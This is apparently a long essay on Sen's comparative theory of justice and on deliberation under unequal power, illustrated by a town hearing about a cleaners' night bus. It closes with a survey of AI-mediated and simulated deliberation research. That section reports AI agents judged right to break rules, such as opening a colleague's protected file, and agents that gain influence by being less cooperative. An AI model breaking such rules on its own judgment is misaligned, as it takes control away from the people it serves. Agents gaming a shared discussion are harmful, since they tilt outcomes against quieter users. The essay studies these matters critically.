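A partial ranking is only as good as its list of criteria, and adding a criterion can easily undo a ranking that was clear before. If X costs more than Y and the town adds low cost to the list, X no longer beats Y, because Y is better in one respect. A new criterion can separate two options that were tied on everything, but it cannot rank two options when the existing criteria already conflict.

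The rule that all criteria must agree lets anyone who likes the usual hearing protect it by insisting on one more criterion that it happens to satisfy. This matters to people whom the present arrangements exclude, because anyone can use the rule as a veto.

As a safeguard, Sen requires the criteria to be reasonable. On Stemplowska's reading, he would discount biased views but would not dismiss impartial ones merely because they conflict. Low cost would pass this test, since the cleaners pay taxes too, but a homeowner's wish to avoid listening to complaints would not. The town still needs some discussion in which people can challenge a proposed criterion, and if the homeowners dominate it, people may accept the homeowners' criteria as common sense.

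A list can also be too short. If the evaluator has not thought about reprisals, X may score better than Y even though the cleaners' manager can see who attends a small afternoon meeting. A cleaner would probably have noticed this at once.

### Do hard comparisons need a theory?

Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, argues that Sen's examples give us no reason to prefer a comparative theory of justice to a theory of perfect justice, because we don't need any theory of justice to know that arbitrary arrests or the subjugation of women make a society worse.

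According to Valentini, we need theories when our intuitions are uncertain or conflict. For example, it is hard to say which is worse, a government that jails people without cause or one that lets some of them live in destitution. Robeyns (2010) gives a less dramatic example in *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*. One welfare state has many badly paid workers with little protection, while another has a decent minimum wage and good benefits but more long-term unemployment. When people argue about which state is more just, they appeal to principles such as equality of opportunity, and Robeyns concludes that they are relying on an account of perfect justice.

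Valentini also thinks that Sen misreads Rawls, his main target, as describing perfect institutions. Rawls proposed principles, and different societies may need different institutions to satisfy them. A society with racial prejudices might need affirmative action to achieve fair equality of opportunity, but the same policy would violate that principle in a society without prejudice.

Rawls's principles allow some comparisons. He gave basic liberties priority over fair opportunity, and fair opportunity priority over the distribution of income. A society that violates basic liberties is therefore more unjust than one that respects them, however unequal the second society's incomes are. His "difference principle" permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, so, as Sen acknowledges, it also lets us compare economic systems by how the worst-off do in each.

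The town could adopt a priority rule of the same kind. If uptake comes first, X beats Y and Y beats Z. If speaking time comes first, Z beats X and X beats Y. Either rule ranks every pair, so Valentini is right that principles can take us further than a list of criteria.

But someone could be certain of a priority rule, such as that uptake matters most, without having any view about what a perfect hearing would be like. Barrett makes a similar objection to using the ideal as a yardstick. Suppose we say that one society is more just than another because it is closer to an ideal society without oppression. To apply this, we need a way of telling which society has more oppression. Once we have that, we can compare the two directly and don't need the ideal.

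Barrett allows an exception for qualities that are best in some middle amount. Speaking time seems to be such a quality, because the town would not want the cleaners to talk all evening, and the evaluator can't score it without knowing what an equal share is. This may not be a real exception, since we could instead say that inequality in speaking time should be as small as possible. Either way, the evaluator needs a standard for only one feature of the hearing, which is much easier to supply than a description of a perfect hearing.

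So Valentini and Sen can both be right. Hard comparisons need principles, which people may find by thinking about a perfect society, as Rawls did, or by thinking about particular injustices.

In *In Defense of Transcendental Institutionalism*, Gledhill defends Rawls in a different way. He thinks Sen's argument works against G. A. Cohen (not the Joshua Cohen of the ideal procedure), who held that justice transcends the facts of the world. But Gledhill reads Rawls as trying, much as Habermas did, to state principles already implicit in people's practices and judgements.

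If this is right, Habermas's conditions of discourse are not much like Sen's Everest, because an official can use them to compare two actual hearings. One such criterion is that nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded. Treated as a set of criteria like this, much of the deliberative ideal can survive Sen's criticism, but not the claim that we must know what everyone would agree to under perfect conditions before we can compare anything.

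### A step up that leads away from the summit

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, A. John Simmons (2010) uses Sen's mountain analogy to argue against him. Simmons grants that we can compare two smaller peaks without knowing about Everest. But if we aim to reach the highest peak, he argues, we should find out where it is before we start to climb, because the easiest way up from where we are may take us further from it.

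Stemplowska gives a political version. Replacing a cruel dictator with an acceptable one may make a country more just, but it may still be a mistake if it weakens the political culture the country would need to become a stable democracy.

Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. On a scale where 100 is full justice, a society at 50 can move to B, which scores 70, or to S, which scores 55. From B it can later reach at most 80, but from S it can reach 95. Someone who compares only B and S will choose B and lose the chance of reaching 95. Robeyns concludes that we need a "navigation map" with our ultimate goal marked on it.

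Something similar could happen in the town. Suppose the council can either give the cleaners a subsidised taxi now or pay for a room where they can meet. The taxi would help them more this winter. But the women may never compare experiences if they ride home separately. By meeting every month, they might eventually get the pavement built and keep the bus.

This is a strong objection to comparing only the immediate results of each choice, but it does not show that we need a picture of perfection. In Robeyns's example, S is the better choice because it leads to 95 while B leads only to 80, and neither is perfect. The choice would be the same if full justice were impossible, or if nobody could say what it was. The council needs a good forecast of what each step would make possible later, and a way of comparing those later situations.

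Robeyns could reply that by the ultimate goal she means the most just state we can reach, which in her example would be 95. That is a reasonable goal, but we would have identified it by comparing the states we can reach. Sen's method allows this, as long as he compares whole courses of action and not just first steps.

The goal also doesn't settle how long people should wait for it. Suppose, crudely, that we add up the scores for each year. If the two stages last equally long, the routes tie, because 70 + 80 and 55 + 95 both equal 150. The slower route has a higher total only if the later stage lasts longer than the earlier one, so a cleaner who retires next year could reasonably want the taxi.

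Stemplowska herself warns against postponing every reform until we know the target. This warning matters most to people who are badly off now, because they are usually the ones who have to wait.

### How do we know when to stop?

Robeyns's second argument is about injustices that people deny. In countries with decades of feminist activism, many citizens believe that women and men already have full equality. Robeyns argues that to assess this belief, we have to say what full equality would involve. Valentini similarly argues that a society has an interest in knowing whether it is already just, so that it can decide whether to reform further or preserve what it has.

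The belief that a hearing is perfectly fair is easier to refute than to confirm. If the chair says that his hearing is perfectly fair, a cleaner can refute him by describing a fairer one that the town could hold. She does not have to prove that her alternative is perfect. To confirm the chair's claim, however, we would need to know that no fairer hearing is possible, and we cannot establish that by comparing the few options we have thought of.

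The comparative method therefore leaves a gap here, though probably not an urgent one, since few councils hold hearings that are close to fully fair. Robeyns makes a stronger point when she observes that activists often use ideals to get people to notice an injustice in the first place. An official who hears that "everyone affected should be able to speak" might ask where the cleaners are, and could then start comparing meeting times.

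Robeyns accepts Sen's practical conclusion in any case. She thinks philosophers give too much attention to perfect justice and too little to changes that would make societies more just. But she points out that many already work on such changes. One of her examples is Young's analysis of who is responsible for sweatshop conditions. In her view, the trouble is that other philosophers tend to regard this work as mere application and give it less prestige.

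### Opinions from outside

Sen also disagrees with Rawls about whose views should count when people reason about justice. The parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance represent a single society. Sen calls this closed impartiality. It removes each member's personal bias but not the biases they all share. He prefers open impartiality, which also requires people to consider how their arrangements look from a distance. He took the idea largely from Adam Smith.

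Smith's own remarks about shoes show how outsiders can expose an assumption that everyone in a group shares. The imaginary Scots who voted shoes for men only were relying on local ideas of shame. Smith reported that in England both sexes would have been ashamed to go barefoot, so an English visitor might well have asked why the women got nothing. But he also reported that neither sex needed leather shoes in France, so a French visitor might have asked why the men got any. The questions outsiders raise will not always favour the people who have least.

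Open impartiality matters to excluded people partly because they may have nobody on their side in the group. Homeowners, officials and even some cleaners may assume that people who work at night have to find their own way home. A transport officer from a town that runs a night service could tell them otherwise. Some of those affected may not belong to the group. If two of the bus's passengers live just over the boundary, they have no vote in the town, and an agreement among its residents would not include them.

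Sen's view of obligation supports this. He argues that in social contract theories, people usually owe each other justice because they all gain from cooperating. This is an awkward basis for the claims of somebody who has little to offer. Sen prefers an argument he finds in the Buddha's teaching, that anyone with the power to reduce an injustice has a reason to do so, whether or not she benefits. The council therefore has a reason to help the cleaners, because it can move a bus stop and they cannot.

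Valentini agrees that theorists should test their views against as many opponents as possible, but she raises a dilemma for Sen. In many societies people believe that women are inferior to men. If Sen lets their views shape the result, public reasoning will contain irreconcilable positions and may settle nothing. If he excludes those views, he is relying on a commitment to moral equality, as Rawls does, and his approach is not much more inclusive than Rawls's.

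Sen should accept the second half of the dilemma. We should listen to distant people mainly because they matter as much as we do, so he can't be neutral about whether they do. But accepting this weakens his position less than Valentini suggests. A commitment to equality is not a description of a perfectly just society. It also doesn't require us to confine the discussion to our fellow citizens, so a real difference from Rawls remains. The town can listen to a visitor, reject his view of women, and still learn something from him about buses.

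Outsiders may share the residents' prejudices or know nothing about the ring road. If the council chooses which outsiders to invite, it may choose those who agree with it. Outsiders' opinions are most useful as questions that the residents then have to answer.

### What decides between X and Z?

Kukathas (2013), in *On Sen on comparative justice*, argues that Sen promises a systematic alternative to Rawls's theory of justice but never supplies one. Kukathas welcomes this because, if there are as many separate values as Sen thinks, justice is only one of them and should not dominate all our thinking about politics. Gledhill agrees that Sen supplies no such alternative, but criticizes him for giving policymakers and citizens little philosophical guidance about how to judge.

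Sen does say who should do the judging. He thinks questions of justice call for public reasoning, and Stemplowska quotes his remark that "discussionless justice" can be "an incarcerating idea". In most cases this is a sensible reply to Kukathas and Gledhill. People who can't agree on how to weigh poverty against unemployment can at least argue about it in public and then vote.

It is less helpful when the options are themselves ways of reasoning in public. To choose between X and Z by holding a hearing, the town must first decide what kind of hearing to hold. It might avoid this problem by holding two meetings on the question, one under each procedure. If both meetings preferred X, the town would have a good reason to adopt it that did not depend on anyone's weights. If each meeting preferred its own procedure, the town could try both for six months and then ask the cleaners which of the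 two had made any difference to what the council did.

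## Should people follow the rules of ideal deliberation when conditions are unequal?

A council can choose what kind of hearing to hold, but the people who attend can usually decide only how to behave at it. Suppose the officials have put one item on the agenda, "What should replace the night bus?", and the chair asks everybody to speak calmly and keep to the subject. The officials can easily comply, because they chose the subject. A cleaner who wants to keep the bus has to either break the rule or spend her three minutes discussing what should replace it.

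Under Cohen's ideal procedure, anyone can add to the agenda. That condition is not met here, so it is not obvious that the cleaners should still meet the others.

### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting the rest is in general no longer the best policy. For example, if a factory has a monopoly and also pollutes a river, breaking up the monopoly removes one fault, but competing firms will probably produce more, and the river will get dirtier.

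*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem beyond markets to the choice of moral and political principles. A similar pattern appeared in the experiments on groups of five, where requiring unanimity raised a lone woman's share of the talking but lowered each woman's share when four of the five members were women.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the bus hearing. The tilt is the officials' influence over the result through the agenda, and the disruption is how far the cleaners depart from calm, on-topic speech. Each point of disruption cancels a point of tilt but also does harm, because people miss arguments when others are shouting. If we add the squares of the remaining tilt and the disruption, the total damage is (tilt − disruption)² + disruption².

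| Disruption | Damage if the agenda is fair (tilt 0) | Damage if the officials have tilted it (tilt 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 |

A perfectly calm hearing is best if the agenda is fair. But when the agenda is biased, a moderately disorderly hearing does half as much damage as a calm one, even though it departs from the ideal in two ways instead of one. Cancelling all of the bias is no better than staying calm, because it takes so much shouting. These results assume that disruption offsets some of the bias. If it offset none, calm would be best even with a biased agenda.

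The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when people can achieve neither the best nor the second-best outcome, they should, under quite general conditions, still meet the ideal conditions one at a time. A chair who wanted to keep his rule could use the same argument. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects it because the effect of any one change depends on its context. The cleaners at the bus hearing know much of that context, including who wrote the agenda and which option it omits.

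### Young's activist and deliberative democrat

In "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001), Young uses two invented characters to consider how people should act when conditions are unequal. The deliberative democrat thinks that people who want more justice should argue with their opponents and look for terms that everyone can accept. The activist thinks such discussions usually favour the powerful, so he prefers pickets, boycotts and sit-ins, though he rejects deliberate violence against people. Young considers him reasonable because he has thought about the alternatives and is willing to justify what he does.

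He makes four challenges, which become harder for the deliberative democrat to answer.

The activist first objects that powerful people often deliberate courteously but in private, excluding everyone else. In 1999, protesters in Seattle complained that the World Trade Organization was making rules for everyone in meetings the public could not observe. The deliberative democrat agrees with this objection because her ideal requires openness and inclusion, and she might join the protest.

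Young's activist next argues that opening deliberation to the public is not enough. One of Young's examples is Oregon, which consulted the public about health care for its poorer residents. Fung (2005) reports in *Deliberation Before the Revolution* that 1,003 residents attended 46 community meetings there in early 1990. Of these, 70% worked in health care or mental health, 67% had degrees and only 9.4% had no medical insurance. The activist thinks that taking part in such a process gives it undeserved legitimacy, while the deliberative democrat thinks people should take part and argue for better recruitment. The deliberative democrat may have been right about Oregon, since Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, believes legislators would probably have accepted a good case for selecting participants at random.

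The third challenge is that officials may offer only a narrow range of alternatives. In 1996 the US Congress abolished the entitlement to public assistance. Young describes a county welfare department that then invites an anti-poverty group to join an advisory council. The council can recommend where to put welfare offices but cannot open more. The group declines and puts pressure on the state legislature instead. The deliberative democrat finds this unhelpful, because somebody has to administer the law as fairly as possible. Young thinks the deliberative democrat has no adequate answer unless she accepts the activist's distrust and helps create forums where people can question the basic arrangements. Most of these forums would have to be outside official policymaking, or even opposed to it.

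Finally, the activist doubts that even those forums would be free. People who disagree fiercely about poverty may all assume that the remedy is to make poor individuals more employable. If inequality has shaped the assumptions they share, their agreement may help preserve it. He therefore uses songs, films and mockery to make people notice what they take for granted. Haslanger has a similar worry about reasoning well with bad concepts. The problem also applies to the activist, since he grew up with the same assumptions as everyone else.

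Young sides with neither of her characters and concludes that theorists should keep their distance from existing institutions and use deliberative ideals mainly to expose exclusion. They should also count street demonstrations and cartoons as democratic communication, along with speeches in parliament. People who want justice need both to argue and to protest, but they usually can't do both at once, and either may overshadow the other. For example, a cleaner who accepts a seat on the council's transport panel will find it awkward to picket the panel's meetings.

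Real activists have similar doubts. Levine and Nierras (2007), in *Activists' Views of Deliberation*, drew on more than 60 interviews and identified more than 20 objections to deliberation. But Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, continues Young's dialogue by putting questions to activists. An obvious one is how people who avoid their opponents would find out that they were wrong.

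### Separate forums

The unofficial forums that Young recommends resemble what the American philosopher Nancy Fraser had earlier called "subaltern counterpublics". Habermas's history described a single public sphere, but Fraser (1990) argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* that there are several, and that members of subordinated groups need their own. She calls these "parallel discursive arenas" (quoted in Ferrarese 2015), where people can develop their own account of who they are and what they need, and then take it to a wider audience.

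A room where the cleaners can meet without their manager would be a very small counterpublic. If they met there before the hearing, they might notice that the question on the agenda is what should replace the bus, although none of them wants to replace it. They could then agree on who will point this out at the hearing.

Judged on its own, a meeting that excludes the homeowners and officials falls well short of ideal deliberation, because they also have a stake in the decision. But it may make the town's discussion as a whole more equal, because the officials already meet without the cleaners every week and the homeowners can talk with their neighbors.

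According to *The Long Life of Nancy Fraser's "Rethinking the Public Sphere"*, deliberative theorists now largely accept Fraser's idea of many competing publics and her proposal that people may speak for their own interests in deliberation, as long as fairness and rights limit what they ask for.

### Pressure in proportion to the refusal

Separate meetings prepare people to speak, but the council can still refuse to discuss what they raise. Fung asks what someone committed to deliberation may do then. He rejects the view that she must rely on persuasion however others behave, which would make her a "political fool", and also the view that anything goes until society is just. Instead he adapts the ethics of civil disobedience, in which people break a law reluctantly, for the sake of justice, after trying legal means. He proposes four principles:

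- Fidelity: she continues to believe that deliberation usually improves decisions, and she puts up with some bad ones.
- Charity: she assumes that others will deliberate in good faith until they show otherwise.
- Exhaustion: she makes reasonable efforts to persuade them before using other means.
- Proportionality: the more completely they reject deliberation, the more pressure she may use, and she uses it to get them to deliberate.

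What a deliberative democrat may do depends on how equal people are and how willing they are to deliberate. If they are roughly equal and willing to listen, she may use only argument. If they are willing but unequal, as at many public hearings, she should press for measures such as trained facilitators or letting the weaker side propose the agenda. If powerful people refuse to deliberate but might change their minds under pressure, she may use publicity, demonstrations and, in serious cases, civil disobedience. If nothing could bring them to deliberate, she has no special duties as a deliberative democrat, only those of ordinary political ethics.

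Fung's main example is a 2001 sit-in at Harvard, where students and workers occupied administrative offices for 21 days to demand a minimum wage of $10.25 an hour for everyone who worked at the university. Harvard's president, Neil Rudenstine, objected that coercion had no place in a community devoted to discussion. Fung thinks this would have been a good argument if Harvard had set wages by discussion, but managers and the market set them. A committee of administrators and professors, with no students or hourly workers, had earlier found that Harvard paid fairly.

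The sit-in ended with a new committee, whose 19 members included four students and three union members. It found that the university was not being a good employer and recommended higher pay. Fung concludes that some coercion was probably necessary to get a fair discussion. That is plausible, but the example doesn't show whether the new committee reached a different result because it had heard from different people or because senators and national newspapers were watching. If publicity made the difference, the protesters influenced the result of the discussion as well as opening it. That may have been good, but it is harder to defend as a way to improve deliberation.

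Fung admits that the campaigners wanted higher wages rather than better deliberation. Most people in their position would want the same. The cleaners want a bus, and they would probably accept one even if the council had not deliberated.

Exhaustion also takes time, and the cleaners have less time than the officials. The Harvard campaigners said they had held dozens of meetings with administrators. A council could easily keep the cleaners talking until the bus was gone by always offering one more meeting. "Reasonable efforts" should therefore have a deadline well before the decision takes effect.

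### An ideal that nobody should copy

Estlund also allows pressure, but he is more explicit about what this means for the ideal. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund, 2006) rejects "mirroring", the doctrine that real discussion should resemble ideal deliberation as far as possible. Cohen had used almost those words. Estlund thinks Habermas did not endorse mirroring, since Habermas preferred public debate outside formal institutions to be "wild" and "anarchic".

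Estlund compares civility with driving on the right in the United States, which drivers have a duty to do as long as most others do. If everyone else were driving on the left, a driver who kept to the right would be dangerous, but she still would not be free to drive wherever she liked. Similarly, when powerful people distort a discussion, the duty to offer only calm reasons is replaced by a less strict duty, which Estlund calls wide civility. People whose views have been denied a fair hearing may then use some power of their own, but only enough to offset the distortion and not merely for selfish ends.

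Estlund's *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* draws partly on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who defended interfering with the expression of dominant views, but it puts more emphasis on amplifying weaker ones. Estlund doesn't expect either method to restore ideal deliberation. If someone with a gun to their head points a gun back, the first threat has less influence on what the two people decide, but they are even further from a discussion without force. The point of offsetting power is to get closer to the result an ideal discussion would have reached.

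On this view, people use the ideal to identify where a real discussion has gone wrong, but they don't have to correct the fault by behaving like ideal deliberators.

Estlund makes an exception for formal meetings, where he thinks participants should stay close to the ideal rules. In his example, rich farmers have bought support for subsidies in a legislature. Opponents should not play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle whenever a supporter speaks in the chamber, but they may do it outside. He argues that strict rules have fewer drawbacks in a formal meeting because people can protest elsewhere, and that they work better there because participants are few, visible and concerned for their reputations.

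These reasons only partly fit the bus hearing. The cleaners can hold a noisy rally on the town hall steps, but most of them will be at work, and the council may have decided by morning. Unlike a councillor, the official who wrote the agenda doesn't have to worry about voters. Estlund says that strict civility belongs in formal meetings "at least when things have not gone too badly wrong". An agenda that omits the only option the cleaners want seems wrong enough to excuse a cleaner who ignores it and talks about keeping the bus. But it doesn't excuse shouting down the homeowners, who didn't write the agenda.

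Fung and Estlund would sometimes disagree about how much pressure is justified. Fung gives considerable weight to whether powerful people are willing to deliberate, while Estlund looks mainly at how much power has distorted the discussion. If the officials were friendly and sincere but had far more influence than the cleaners realised, Fung would recommend a better facilitator, and Estlund might allow a louder rally.

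Both treat disruption as a remedy for unequal power. Pineda, in *Enacting democracy*, thinks deliberative theorists are biased towards civility and overlook the value that disorderly protest would have even among equals. Estlund can agree in part, because he wants boldness and offence in public life as a source of new ideas. But an argument that disruption offsets unequal power can't justify protest where power is already equal.

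### What a defender of the ideal would have to give up

A defender of idealized deliberation can accept most of these practical criticisms. She can support separate meetings, off-topic speeches and even sit-ins, and still say that a law is legitimate only if free and equal people could agree to it. But she has to give up the claim that real people should behave like the people in the ideal. Outside formal meetings, the ideal also loses most of its value as a target for institutions.

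She then needs another way to tell people what to do. If protesters aim for the result that ideal deliberators would have reached, they face the same difficulty as the official who tried to imagine the cleaners' side of the discussion, because they don't know what that result is. But they may need to know only which way the real discussion is biased. A cleaner can see that the agenda favours closure without knowing whether the town should keep the bus, much as Sen's method lets her compare two hearings without knowing what a perfect one would be like. It is much harder for her to know when she has offset the bias and should stop.

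### Who decides that the hearing is unfair?

The homeowners may also believe that power is against them, perhaps because they think the council is afraid of the cleaners' union. If they answer the cleaners' two points of disruption with two of their own, the tilt goes back to 4 and the damage rises to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, which is worse than the 16 if everyone had stayed calm. Estlund permits disruption only by people who really are at a disadvantage, but people will act on what they believe. He acknowledges the risk of escalation and leaves people to judge for themselves, as with civil disobedience.

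Most hearings have no neutral judge of whether the discussion is fair. The chair has a stake in the answer, and the person best placed to see the unfairness may be someone nobody believes. The philosopher James Bohman gives social critics the task of exposing such distortions. Beauvais asks what happens when the critic is a working-class Black woman whom her society already disregards. If she had to convince everybody that the discussion was unfair before she could act, she might never be able to act at all.

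People can at least rely on signs that others can check, such as who wrote the agenda, who could attend, and whether anybody answered the last three cleaners who spoke. They can also begin with mild measures. If the cleaners think the agenda is as likely to be fair as tilted, the average damage in the table is 6 for one point of disruption and 8 for either perfect calm or two points. Asking the chair to add "keep the bus" to the agenda does even less damage, and they will learn something about his good faith from his answer. This gives even someone who does not care much about deliberation a good reason to follow Fung's principles of charity and exhaustion.

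### The risk of polarisation

Separate forums carry a different risk. Fung (2007), in *Democratic Theory and Political Science*, cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that discussion can drive people further apart instead of moderating their views. This is easy to imagine in a group whose members already agree, because they will mostly hear new arguments for what they believe. Fraser herself denies that separate forums are "always necessarily virtuous", in a passage reproduced by Anti-Democracy Agenda (2010).

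James Fishkin and his colleagues found no strong tendency to polarise in Deliberative Polls, perhaps because of the moderators and briefing materials. The cleaners could not simply adopt those safeguards, because if the council supplied the moderator and the briefing, the women would be back in the kind of meeting they had gone there to avoid.

A group can be right to move further from the majority. The women who met with Carmita Wood came to a view of office life that most employers would have thought extreme, and they were right. The homeowners' conversations can polarise too, although probably nobody would call the result a counterpublic. We can judge a group only by whether its views hold up when its members present them to people who disagree, not by how far those views have moved.

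A more immediate danger is that a separate forum will silence its own minority. One of the cleaners may live on the other side of town and prefer the taxi. After a month of meetings about saving the bus, she could find it harder to say so to her colleagues than to the council. The cleaners could let her speak for herself at the hearing, even if doing so weakens their case.

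## How do AI systems use idealized or simulated deliberation?

The official who imagines what the cleaners would say has so far been a person. AI researchers have proposed that a machine do this instead, and have built systems that already do parts of it.

Under some proposals, an AI system would aim for what people would endorse if they were better informed and reasoned well. In simulated deliberation, AI agents play all the participants. In AI-mediated deliberation, people give their own opinions and an AI system drafts, summarises or moderates.

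Whichever approach they take, designers have to decide whom to include, what counts as better reasoning, who predicts what people would accept, and how to combine the predictions. Any of these choices could exclude a cleaner's views, and she might find that harder to notice than a meeting chair politely dismissing what she said.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of very powerful AI, proposed a target he called coherent extrapolated volition. He illustrated the idea with a person choosing between two boxes. She wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense she wants box B, because she would choose it if she knew what was inside.

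Yudkowsky's AI would start from people as they are and predict what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes these improved people shared. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to hold back than to act. His essay described this aim but gave no method for achieving it.

The proposal includes everybody, and it could help a cleaner who has learned to ask for nothing but might ask for a lot if she knew what other towns provide. But the same reasoning could be used to dismiss what she says. If the AI predicts that a wiser version of her would accept the taxi, her objection seems mistaken, like a wrong guess about which box holds a diamond. We can check that guess by opening the box, but we have no similar way to check what a wiser cleaner would want.

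The phrase about growing up further together is meant to include what people learn from one another. The AI would therefore have to predict the history of movements that never happened, which was also the difficulty with the full-information reply. A very capable AI might do this much better than the official, but the cleaners would still have to accept the result on trust.

### Shortcuts to an ideal bargain

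*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent proposal that includes ways of saving effort. (This is Sydney Levine, not the Peter Levine who defends demands for reasons.) It starts from the view that when people value different things, we can decide what to do by asking what they would agree to under ideal conditions. The imagined bargainers are rational and have perfect information and unlimited time, and each must expect to do better under the agreement than under her best alternative.

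Nobody can work this out for most real decisions, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate it. An AI can have people bargain, simulate their bargaining, or reuse the result of an earlier bargain. The bargain can be about a single case, about how much weight to give each person's welfare, or about a general rule. Combining these gives nine methods:

| | A single case | Weights for people's welfare | A general rule |
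|---|---|---|---|
| People bargain | A citizens' assembly discusses one question | A health body negotiates how to share scarce resources | A legislature negotiates a law |
| The AI simulates a bargain | It models what each party would say and accept | It estimates how much weight a choice would seem to give each person | It imagines what would happen if everyone followed the rule |
| The AI reuses a result | It follows a precedent | It applies stored weights, perhaps equal ones | It follows a stored rule |

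The methods towards the bottom right are cheaper but less accurate. To choose among them, the AI could estimate how much each person would gain from the arrangement that a method leads to, multiply the gains together and subtract the cost of using the method. It would then use the method with the highest expected value of

(gain₁ × gain₂ × … × gainₙ) − cost.

Multiplying people's gains gives some protection to those who would get little, because the product is zero if anyone's gain is zero. The AI can also reconsider a stored rule when circumstances change. For example, a town might ban noise after ten, but if all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's party, enforcing the ban would not serve the people it was meant to protect.

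Whether a person gains from an agreement depends on the baseline. Suppose a cleaner rates no service at 0, the taxi at 4 and the bus at 7. If the baseline is no service, the taxi is a gain of 4 and she should accept it, but if the baseline is the bus she already has, the taxi is a loss of 3 and she should refuse. Levine and colleagues use what would happen without cooperation as the baseline. The council would close the route if the cleaners didn't agree, so the cleaners' baseline is no service. People whom others can safely ignore therefore start from a low baseline, and an AI could conclude that they would settle for very little.

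Levine and colleagues tested part of the scheme by prompting four language models in different ways. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. Following the usual rule was right in half the cases, while in the other half everyone involved would benefit if the AI broke it. Models told to follow rules wrote little but did poorly on the hard cases, while those told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on the stakes and how unusual the case was had results in between.

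The experiment shows that models can trade effort for accuracy when asked to. But the researchers wrote the answer key themselves, based on what they thought a simulated bargain would produce, so a high score does not show that the people affected would have agreed. The researchers recommend real bargaining for new situations that involve many people, but leave open how an AI should recognise these situations.

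### Agents that deliberate for absent users

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) calls this "AI-delegated deliberation" and distinguishes it from pure simulation because each agent represents a real person who can correct it. But no person speaks while the agents deliberate, so it has much in common with simulation.

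An agent first interviews its user and stores a written memory of her views. At intervals she has chosen, it joins any open discussions for which it judges the memory sufficient and writes an opinion for her without consulting her again. Agents can read one another's opinions, and if an agent judges that an important position is missing, it can propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time, picks the winner. The user can later edit anything her agent did, and the site recalculates the result.

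She can also send her agent to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews her about the topic first. The interview seems to make the agents' opinions less alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

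Low and colleagues suspect that the output reflects the language model's view of a topic instead of the user's. That seems likely, but only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who agree to be interviewed may already have more unusual views.

User corrections are supposed to catch this kind of error. The site emails users every week about the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not those it has already submitted elsewhere.

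The agents also decide which discussions they have enough information to join. If a cleaner kept her interview answers short because she did not expect to be understood, her agent might stay out of the discussion about the bus.

### Which agents get their way?

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that argue with one another on people's behalf. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then joins a discussion in which every agent sends one message per round under an alias. Another AI, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy during the discussion. This format removes several inequalities found in human groups, since the agents take turns and nobody can tell which of them represent women or people with accents.

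Anthis and colleagues first used simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers therefore changed the topic to dividing a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one wanted by the person it represented. If she wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15. These add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity would be 100 − 20 = 80.

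Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying language model. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on one company's model rather than another's. Using structured logic rather than personal stories and appeals to emotion made no significant difference to an agent's influence.

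These agents rewarded assertiveness, one of the styles Young thought deliberation favours, though they did not seem to penalise storytelling. A person who asks her agent to be brief and polite would lose influence without knowing it, while somebody who understands how the system works could do much better. In a later study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this sort of manipulation.

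In that study, 746 Americans tried three procedures. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they discussed a budget directly with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them in such a discussion, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. They considered the first two procedures about equally fair. However, one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and people who had less cooperative agents liked being represented more.

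The other agents in each discussion spoke for invented people, so the study does not show whether agents can fairly combine the interests of several real people. As with the surveys of jurors, participants may have been satisfied even if they had little influence. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

### The Habermas Machine

In AI-mediated deliberation, people at least write their own opinions. The best-known system, the Habermas Machine, comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who never spoke to one another:

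1. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The machine combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selected the most successful statements.
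5. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the winner went back to everyone for written criticism.
6. The machine drafted and selected new statements in the light of the criticisms. The group voted again, and then each person chose between the original winner and the revised one.

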